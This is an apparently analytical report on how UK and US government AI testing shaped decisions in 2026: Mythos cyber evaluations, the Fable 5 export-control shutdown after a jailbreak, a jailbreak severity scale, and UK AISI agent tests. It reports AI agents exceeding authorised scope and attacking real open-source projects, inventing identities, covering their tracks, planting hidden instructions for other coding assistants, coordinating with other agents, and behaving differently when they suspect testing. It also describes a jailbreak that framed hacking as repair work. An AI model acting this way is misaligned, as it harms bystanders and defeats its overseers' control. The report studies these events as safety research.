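Financial regulators did more than most, but Anthropic's announcement had already alarmed them. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the NCSC were already due to discuss Mythos before UK AISI published anything, at a meeting of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, co-chaired by the Bank and the banks' trade body, UK Finance. The published result therefore did not cause the meeting, though officials may have known the result privately.

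The group met on 22 April and concluded that the financial industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Regulators nevertheless kept adding to their advice. On 15 May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told financial companies to be ready to fix more software flaws more quickly, manage risks from suppliers and recover quickly from attacks. The FCA's text of the joint statement does not credit UK AISI, and a note at the end says it is not meant to introduce new expectations. The statement is third-level evidence. Such advice can still matter to regulated companies. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) told the law firm's clients that the statement sent a clear signal about how the FCA expected them to apply existing rules.

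UK AISI's results appear more clearly in the Bank's work that summer. UK Finance (2026) reported that the Bank's July Financial Stability Report used UK AISI's tests to show that the latest models could carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help. The Bank also included the main limitation, that the tests did not show models could reliably break into well-defended targets. Two days after the report came out, Bailey wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. His *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) cited UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 as evidence that Mythos was "no longer the only model of its kind".

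The Bank's more serious assessment of the risk is therefore fourth-level evidence. Bailey's letter also contains reasons to doubt that the test was decisive. He wrote that the Bank had focused on frontier AI and cyber risk since the release of Mythos, not since UK AISI's test. On 1 April, before the announcement, the Bank had told the committee that it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests of the financial sector. By July it thought those tests would probably need to put more weight on attacks that disrupt many companies at once. It was also considering tougher recovery standards, such as the ability to rebuild critical systems from scratch in an isolated environment. UK AISI's results may have contributed to these plans, but Bailey did not say how much.

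The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) also warns that fixing flaws could itself become a source of risk, because companies that have to make many rushed repairs may cause outages. This could happen even if nobody used AI for an attack. Anthropic claimed to have found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software using Mythos Preview, and defenders would have to deal with the real ones. That claim did not depend on UK AISI's result of 3 out of 10 in the simulated attack.

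UK AISI could also influence banks more directly. In May, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group brought financial companies together with UK AISI and the NCSC, so UK AISI's experts could answer questions that couldn't be answered from a published score. The group published guidance on frontier AI in June. Bailey wrote that many companies were already using AI to strengthen their defences, but he didn't connect this with UK AISI's tests.

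### Governments without access

Other governments' responses give some idea of what Britain might have done without its own test. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, summoned bank chiefs in the week of Anthropic's announcement, before UK AISI published its findings.

Ireland's *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model* came out on 13 April, the day UK AISI published its result. The agency had reviewed Anthropic's technical material and wrote that the model was "currently unavailable for independent testing", but it thought the capabilities Anthropic described appeared to be a significant change. Three days later, CSC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026) told organisations on the Isle of Man to patch quickly, restrict access and remove exposed systems. The advice came after UK AISI's result and is consistent with it, so it reaches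 the third level, but Anthropic's announcement could also explain it.

If Ireland and the United States responded without UK AISI's published result, Britain would probably have issued some kind of warning without it too. This is why the ministers' letter does not reach the fifth level. The comparison is imperfect, because without the result Britain might have waited longer or written only to banks instead of to every business.

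The test may have had a slower effect abroad by making UK AISI an example for other governments. The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering rules similar to the British approach for vetting AI models, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June. But the newspaper called the institute's work in general a blueprint and did not credit the Mythos test.

### What the independent result added

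Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound powerful. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, was among the researchers who warned that early claims could overstate the immediate threat, and people had given similar warnings about earlier AI tools. UK AISI had less reason to exaggerate, though a dramatic result also helps a young institute justify its budget. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, thought the evaluation brought "much needed rigorous realism to the frenzy". He compared Mythos to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper but has not yet faced a great one.

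UK AISI's result supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking, but it also showed how limited the evidence was. An official who read only Anthropic's announcement might have concluded that any network was now at risk. UK AISI's findings gave officials more reason to protect small, poorly maintained networks first, since ordinary precautions such as installing security updates promptly are most useful there. Bailey's letter includes this distinction, but the ministers' letter does not.

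UK AISI may also have influenced Anthropic privately. It had early access to the model, and Anthropic could have considered its findings when deciding how widely to release the model. Neither has said that this happened, and because Anthropic had concerns of its own, there is no good reason to assume it did.

The GPT-5.5 test showed officials that a second company's model could finish the same attack, which they could not learn from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had withheld a model with the same score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics' argument that people should worry less, because the models were similar and GPT-5.5's launch had not caused a cyber catastrophe. But UK AISI had only shown that the models could attack weakly defended networks, and OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some misuse. Those safeguards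 were incomplete, since UK AISI's red team got past them in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

The similarity between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also made it riskier for officials to rely on Anthropic's restraint. Even if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview restricted indefinitely, attackers could have used another company's model. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June. Officials could have learned of the similarity without UK AISI, because other public benchmarks also showed that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview. But Bailey cited the institute's test when he told Parliament that Mythos was no longer unique.

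## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, which had been public for three days, and Claude Mythos 5, a restricted version. The British warnings about Mythos Preview had left Anthropic free to choose who could use its models, but the export controls took that choice away. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, this was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

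The order followed a test in which researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government apparently did not run that test. Government testers had worked on those safeguards before the launch, and CAISI tested them again before the government lifted the controls.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber-defence programme. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that looked for requests for help with hacking and passed them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

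Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In the weeks before the release, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. SecurityBrief Asia reported that outsiders in a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, also failed to find one in more than 1,000 hours. A UK AISI researcher said publicly that the institute had made progress towards one, which is compatible with Anthropic's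 statement. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find one.

Anthropic had told the government the release date several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials and shared its researchers' report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so officials may have found its warning more believable than a rival's.

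The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

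Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg obtained. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to any other country or to any "foreign person", even one inside the United States or employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The administration intended the controls to force a complete shutdown, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi cites.

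The order applied to allies too. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, and the administration refused. One official called such exemptions "completely illogical". The order, a response to a weakness in the safeguards, also raised concern that UK AISI would lose access, although it was one of the teams that had been looking for such weaknesses.

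On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted them on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change on X.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, has given the fullest independent description of the finding, and says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave several Anthropic models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary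 repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

Anthropic's second account of the finding is a little less favourable to the company than its first. On the day of the order, it mentioned only that the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code showing how someone could exploit a flaw, which is closer to an attack than listing bugs is.

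Anthropic also tried to reproduce the results with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, so neither Anthropic nor the US government could have stopped an attacker from using it.

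### The dispute over its seriousness

Officials treated the finding as a jailbreak that Anthropic had refused to deal with. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of the company and the government had found it. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, he said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access.

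Anthropic accepted that the technique got past a safeguard but called it narrow. It said the researchers had only reached the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution. It argued that such a small finding should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, companies would essentially have to stop releasing advanced models, because every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses of this kind.

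Moussouris went further and denied that it was a bypass. People who defend networks need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and write tests to check it. She thought the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at this work. She had seen export controls go wrong before. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, restricted "intrusion software" so broadly that the rules covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris later helped negotiate exemptions for them.

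Anthropic chose Moussouris to review the report, which is a reason for some caution about her account. But in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said the company was not paying her, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Her description of the finding also largely agrees with Anthropic's. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order. Little can be inferred about the finding from their number, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. They were mainly vouching for the models' value to defenders.

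The best argument for the government is that a safeguard failed, regardless of what the researchers obtained. In thezvi's version of this argument, a bear escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, but the escape matters more than the harmless outcome. He rejects the comparison because he thinks nothing went wrong, but it points to a gap in Anthropic's evidence. Weaker models could also find the software flaws Amazon reported, so comparing models on those flaws cannot show what the technique would achieve on harder code. Like any successful attack, Amazon's demonstration gives only a lower bound on what the technique can achieve. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

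thezvi proposes an experiment to settle the question. Take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos found and weaker models could not. Let people who don't know where the flaw is try to exploit the software, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. If the people with Fable 5 do no better, the technique gives attackers nothing new. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", and it may have run tests like this, but the comparisons it published cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

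The government published even less. Its letter gave no specific details of its concern, and Anthropic said that by the evening of 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had to work from a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so officials may have had evidence that neither Anthropic nor Moussouris had seen. Semafor, quoted in The Executive Brief, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak, though the evidence for this was unclear. Even if the suspicion was right, the group's use of the jailbreak wouldn't show that the technique was powerful, because the group could have found the same flaws with Kimi K2.7.

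It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix anything. The company trained a new classifier within 18 days, so some kind of repair was possible. But it could hardly have designed, trained and tested one in 90 minutes, so withdrawal was the only immediate option. The government has some support here from thezvi, who called the whole affair "beyond stupid" but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

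### How much government testing mattered

Amazon's report almost certainly changed the government's decision. Officials had not objected to the launch, but they ordered the shutdown within about a day of Amazon's calls. The administration's long-running dispute with Anthropic may have made officials less patient, but it does not explain why they acted that Friday. On the scale used for the earlier cases, the evidence that this private evaluation changed a decision is close to the fifth level.

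No such evidence links the order to a government evaluation. Government testers had attacked the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which was, if anything, a reason not to issue the order. They may have noticed this narrower weakness and judged it harmless, or they may never have tried anything like it. Their results may also never have reached the officials who met Jassy. In any case, thousands of hours of mostly reassuring tests carried less weight in the White House than one company's report.

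Government testing had a more visible role in the models' return. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Paubox reported that CAISI stress-tested the new classifiers before Anthropic deployed them. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

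That verdict is public only in Anthropic's words. Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, so outsiders could not see what it had tested, for how long, or with what reservations. Anthropic had an obvious reason to quote the most flattering part, but inventing a verdict from the department that had just shut down its product would have been risky, and Lutnick's own statement was friendly. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

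If Anthropic quoted CAISI correctly, CAISI thought the safeguards were extraordinarily strong even before the repair. That is awkward for the government, because it means the tests did not show that Fable 5 had been unsafe on 12 June. The tests may have persuaded officials that the order was an overreaction, or they may have given officials who already wanted to end the dispute a technical reason to do so. Lutnick mentioned analysis but did not name CAISI or any result. Fable 5's return is therefore third-level evidence, perhaps bordering on the fourth. Face-to-face talks, the security experts' letter and Anthropic's promises to the government could each have contributed.

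The safeguard tests probably had even less influence on the partial return of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. The government approved a particular group of American users, which is a judgement about whom to trust with the model.

### The repair and the promises

Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so a differently worded request might get through more often. An attacker might also succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, unless Anthropic's monitoring caught the attacker first.

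Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. For the code in Amazon's report, the repair therefore mostly changed which model would look for flaws. It protects people only if Fable 5 would have found something that Opus 4.8 cannot, and the dispute did not settle whether it would.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Moussouris meant that nobody could block the technique, she was wrong, but she was right that blocking it would make the model less useful for ordinary code repairs.

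Later testing suggests that the revised safeguards are strong by industry standards. In July, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on each of four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest, which included Fable 5. These results do not show how much the June repair contributed, because CAISI had reportedly thought highly of the original safeguards too.

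Along with the repair, Anthropic made several commitments to the US government:

- For models that significantly advance what AI can do in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also take part in a clearinghouse for software flaws created by Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before the suspension.
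- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government tests and research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this continued existing work, since Anthropic had been giving CAISI access to unreleased models for nearly two years. The promised staff and computing power could make a practical difference, but Anthropic gave no amounts or deadlines. Its promises are to the American government, so it did not break any of them when it later released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI.

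The suspension may have influenced other companies more than any promise did. One person told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would want to risk the same treatment. An administration official said any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. OpenAI then released its GPT-5.6 models in stages, and Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests that the Fable affair had frightened the company. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to be careful.

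Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the models' return but warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Paubox reported. Anthropic wanted governments to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

In 2025, engineers would probably have just fixed a problem like the one Amazon found. OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent while the product stayed on sale. In June 2026, a weakness that had caused no known harm led to a worldwide shutdown. The models were different, and an official told Axios that only models above the bar set by Mythos counted as national security threats. The distinction is sensible, but nobody had written down how serious a bypass of such a model had to be before the government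 would act, so the officials' call for a recall and Anthropic's offer of a patch could both be reasonable.

When the models returned, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a shared way to rate jailbreaks. In July it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

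The level depends on the sum of four scores. The first is capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If this is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. The others measure how many different tasks the technique works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if a repair would take a long time.

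Because the scale compares a jailbreak with other tools, the same result can be serious one year and trivial a few years later. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored highly. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score CJS-0.

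By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published the first version of its own framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its purpose as giving developers a common method for measuring attempts to get past their cybersecurity safeguards. It is very similar to Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* could not confirm that one grew out of the other. The Forum scores each component from zero to three:

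| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to using the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyber-attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

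The first two components measure severity, the last two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the result. A zero means that ordinary security procedures are enough, not that a developer can ignore the jailbreak.

Amazon's finding would score high for ease of discovery, since newspapers have printed the technique. Its score for capability gain depends on whose account is right. If the technique gives people only what they could already get from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, it scores zero and needs a routine fix at most. If it gives them access to most of Mythos 5's capabilities, it scores close to three. The scale would not have settled the argument on 12 June, but both sides could have used it to decide which experiment to run.

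The companies that wrote the jailbreak rating sell the models it will cover, and Techzine described Anthropic as bidding to write the rulebook for the whole industry. Because the rating compares a jailbreak with existing tools, it can also hide a general decline in safety. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in other companies' models scores lower, although attackers have become more dangerous. The rating is still useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is less suitable for a government that wants to know whether the overall danger is acceptable.

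A severity rating also can't serve as a threshold until someone decides what action it should trigger. Anthropic promised to start adding preliminary protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, for example if attackers were using one to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It did not say at what severity level it would withdraw a model, or at what level a government should be able to order a withdrawal. The Forum is taking comments on its framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

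## UK tests of AI agents from July to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI published two results about harmful things that AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) did without being asked. The first came from an accident in July, when agents in a hacking test targeted real people. For the second, the institute simulated similar events to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The dispute over Fable 5 that summer was about a different problem, which was what people could get a model to do by wording a request cleverly.

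OpenAI began releasing Astra even though it had the second result by that day. It tightened its controls on agents that summer, but it attributed the change mainly to its own tests and a break-in by its own agents.

### The 122 runs in July

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The institute used the runs to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a flag. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

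The agents worked in sandboxes isolated from UK AISI's other systems. But UK AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' classifiers for detecting hacking. On the morning of 28 July, three days after the test began, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped all the runs within about an hour.

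In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The most serious incident was an attempted supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will use. A Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of a software project, then invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

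Agents also sent messages and files, some of them malicious, to real people and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. The institute also hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet, or that they must not deceive people. But the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

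Because the people were real, this is better evidence than a simulation that such attacks can happen in the real world, but it is poor evidence of how often they would happen. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), but the runs were not independent. GPT-5.6 Sol's first unauthorised action included reusing a GitHub access token, which works like a password, that another company's agent had left in public. Without that token, it might have done less, or nothing. The institute also could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

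UK AISI later studied the behaviour in simulation, where it could test other models safely. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that most of the models tested took some unauthorised actions, and that Mythos 5 did so most often. This makes it less likely that the July events were a one-off caused by a badly configured test.

The investigation also covered the reasons models gave for not completing an attack. Some wrote that it would be harmful or outside the task, while others cited practical obstacles. The difference matters to developers because a model that stops only when an attack looks too difficult may carry on once it is more capable. However, many records contained a mix of reasons, and some were hard to interpret.

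### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI built a test for Astra based on the recent supply-chain attacks. The test gave Astra a hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, on a computer that appeared to have internet access by accident. Another language model simulated the internet by generating the output whenever Astra used a tool, so Astra's attacks could not reach anyone.

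*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains how the researchers imitated long tasks. When an agent runs out of room for text, it usually continues from a summary of its work so far. The researchers wrote such summaries into the starting situations to begin partway through a task. They ran each situation five times, for up to 200 turns, with Astra on its highest reasoning setting and its hacking safeguards off. They thought the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

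The institute published its findings on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. In some runs, it first made honest contributions to a project to win its developers' trust.

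Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

The main limitation is that Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test would show much less about what it would do on the real internet. UK AISI did not dismiss the result on these grounds, because models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

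### Why the rate is hard to use

The attack rate depended heavily on a few words in the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's test, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. UK AISI later published a rate of 29.2% for the same model, so the starting situations or the scoring presumably differed.

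Help Net Security's headline is accurate for a few runs, but readers who see it alongside the 29.2% figure could easily and mistakenly conclude that Astra ignores a clear ban nearly a third of the time.

The ranking of the models can reverse depending on the test. OpenAI presented Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its own tests support this, as does a test by Apollo Research, a private evaluator, that gave models a chance to falsify data. The first and last rows below come from Help Net Security and the OpenAI system card. The second comes from the launch announcement, as quoted by Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The third comes from the system card.

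| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour flagged in simulated coding work | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Apollo Research: falsified data | 0.17% | 36% |

All four results could be right. OpenAI's coding test used 54,218 tasks from its staff's work, most of which were probably very different from a hacking challenge that several attempts had already failed to solve. Astra may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck on a hard problem with an apparent way out. It may also have behaved well in some tests because it suspected it was being tested. In the coding simulation, its reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo thought Astra's low rates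 of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly for this reason.

To decide whether to release a model, a developer would need to estimate how many attacks would reach real people. A rough formula is

$$A = N \cdot s \cdot r \cdot m$$

where *N* is the number of tasks that customers give the model, *s* is the share that resemble the test, *r* is the attack rate in those situations, and *m* is the chance that the safeguards miss an attack. UK AISI's test gives an estimate only of *r*.

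In a hypothetical example, customers give the model a million tasks a week, one task in 10,000 resembles the test, and the safeguards miss one attack in ten. Just over one attack a week would get through at an attack rate of 12%, and about one every 25 weeks at 0.4%. If one task in 100 resembled the test, both figures would be 100 times higher. OpenAI could use its own traffic to estimate what share of tasks resemble the test, but an outside tester has no good way to do so.

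The low rate of 2 attacks in 500 runs is also uncertain. Its Wilson interval, the same measure used earlier for the Mythos results, is about 0.1% to 1.4%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because repeated runs from the same starting situation tend to have similar outcomes.

Even a precise estimate would not settle whether to release a model, because there is no agreed rate of attacks at which a developer should hold one back. *Path to Astra* treats unauthorised action by the model and misuse by people as the two dangers OpenAI's safeguards must cover, so UK AISI's finding was clearly relevant to the company's decision. But unlike the universal jailbreaks of 2025, an attack in a simulation did not reveal a specific fault for engineers to repair, and OpenAI could not tell from it whether Astra was safe enough to sell.

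The comparisons within the test are easier to use. Telling the agent plainly that the internet was out of bounds cut the rate about thirtyfold, and a company running an agent can do the same with almost no effort. It can also make the software wait for a human whenever the agent asks for permission, instead of sending an automatic reply. These measures protect others only if the people running agents adopt them. Gooding points out that a maintainer who receives an agent's code probably won't know what task the agent was given or why it chose that project. The maintainer may bear the damage, and the company that could prevent it has less work to do if it lets the agent act alone.

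### What the companies did

UK AISI told OpenAI about the July incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it, and both published accounts the next day. OpenAI thanked the institute and promised to review how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how the company assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, what monitoring it expects, and when a test should stop.

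OpenAI gave two incidents as reasons for the review, the UK AISI incident and one involving Irregular, a private testing company. Irregular's agents were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them, and a model broke into a real website because it had the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI's promise is fourth-level evidence on the scale used earlier, because the company named the UK AISI incident as a reason for acting. But it promised to change how it supervises testers, not to repair a model. The Irregular incident alone might have led to the same review.

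UK AISI wrote in its incident report that it was working with both companies to investigate. The report doesn't mention when Anthropic learned what Mythos 5 had done, or anything that Anthropic changed.

OpenAI published the system card for Astra on 3 September, the day the rollout began, and the card includes UK AISI's findings. OpenAI edited the card several times that month, but its list of changes does not include adding the findings. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported the main result in its coverage of the launch. OpenAI therefore had that result before the release, which came 25 days before the institute published its own account. It may not have had the 29.2% figure, which is not in the card's section on UK AISI's test.

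OpenAI did add a safeguard that fits the finding, a monitoring system that checks for unauthorised behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for a customer. Gooding notes that the system works with a delay, so an agent can do harm before anything stops it. OpenAI says it modelled the system on one it already used internally, and it does not credit UK AISI. The public evidence that the Astra test influenced OpenAI is therefore at the second level, meaning that the company cited the result.

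OpenAI had stronger reasons of its own to act. In July, its agents broke out of an internal hacking test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The system card says OpenAI introduced strict controls on training and testing after that attack. In August it added isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and more monitoring, because its own preliminary evaluations suggested that Astra might have reached the company's highest level of hacking ability. After the break-in, OpenAI would probably have done most of this even if UK AISI had never run a test.

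In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests, after a mistake left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. The UK tests would therefore not be the only possible cause of any later tightening at Anthropic.

The Astra result was probably more useful to people outside OpenAI. According to Gooding, the launch announcement praised Astra for respecting the limits of its tasks and left out the independent findings that undercut this. A customer or journalist could read them in the system card and see that Astra's good behaviour depended on the situation. Nothing in the card shows that OpenAI delayed the launch because of the findings.

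### The institute's own accident

The July incident was both a safety finding and a failure by UK AISI. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the models' safety filters off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) presented the incident more positively, as something the testers had uncovered. Scientific American stressed that the agents had not escaped, because the institute had chosen to give them internet access.

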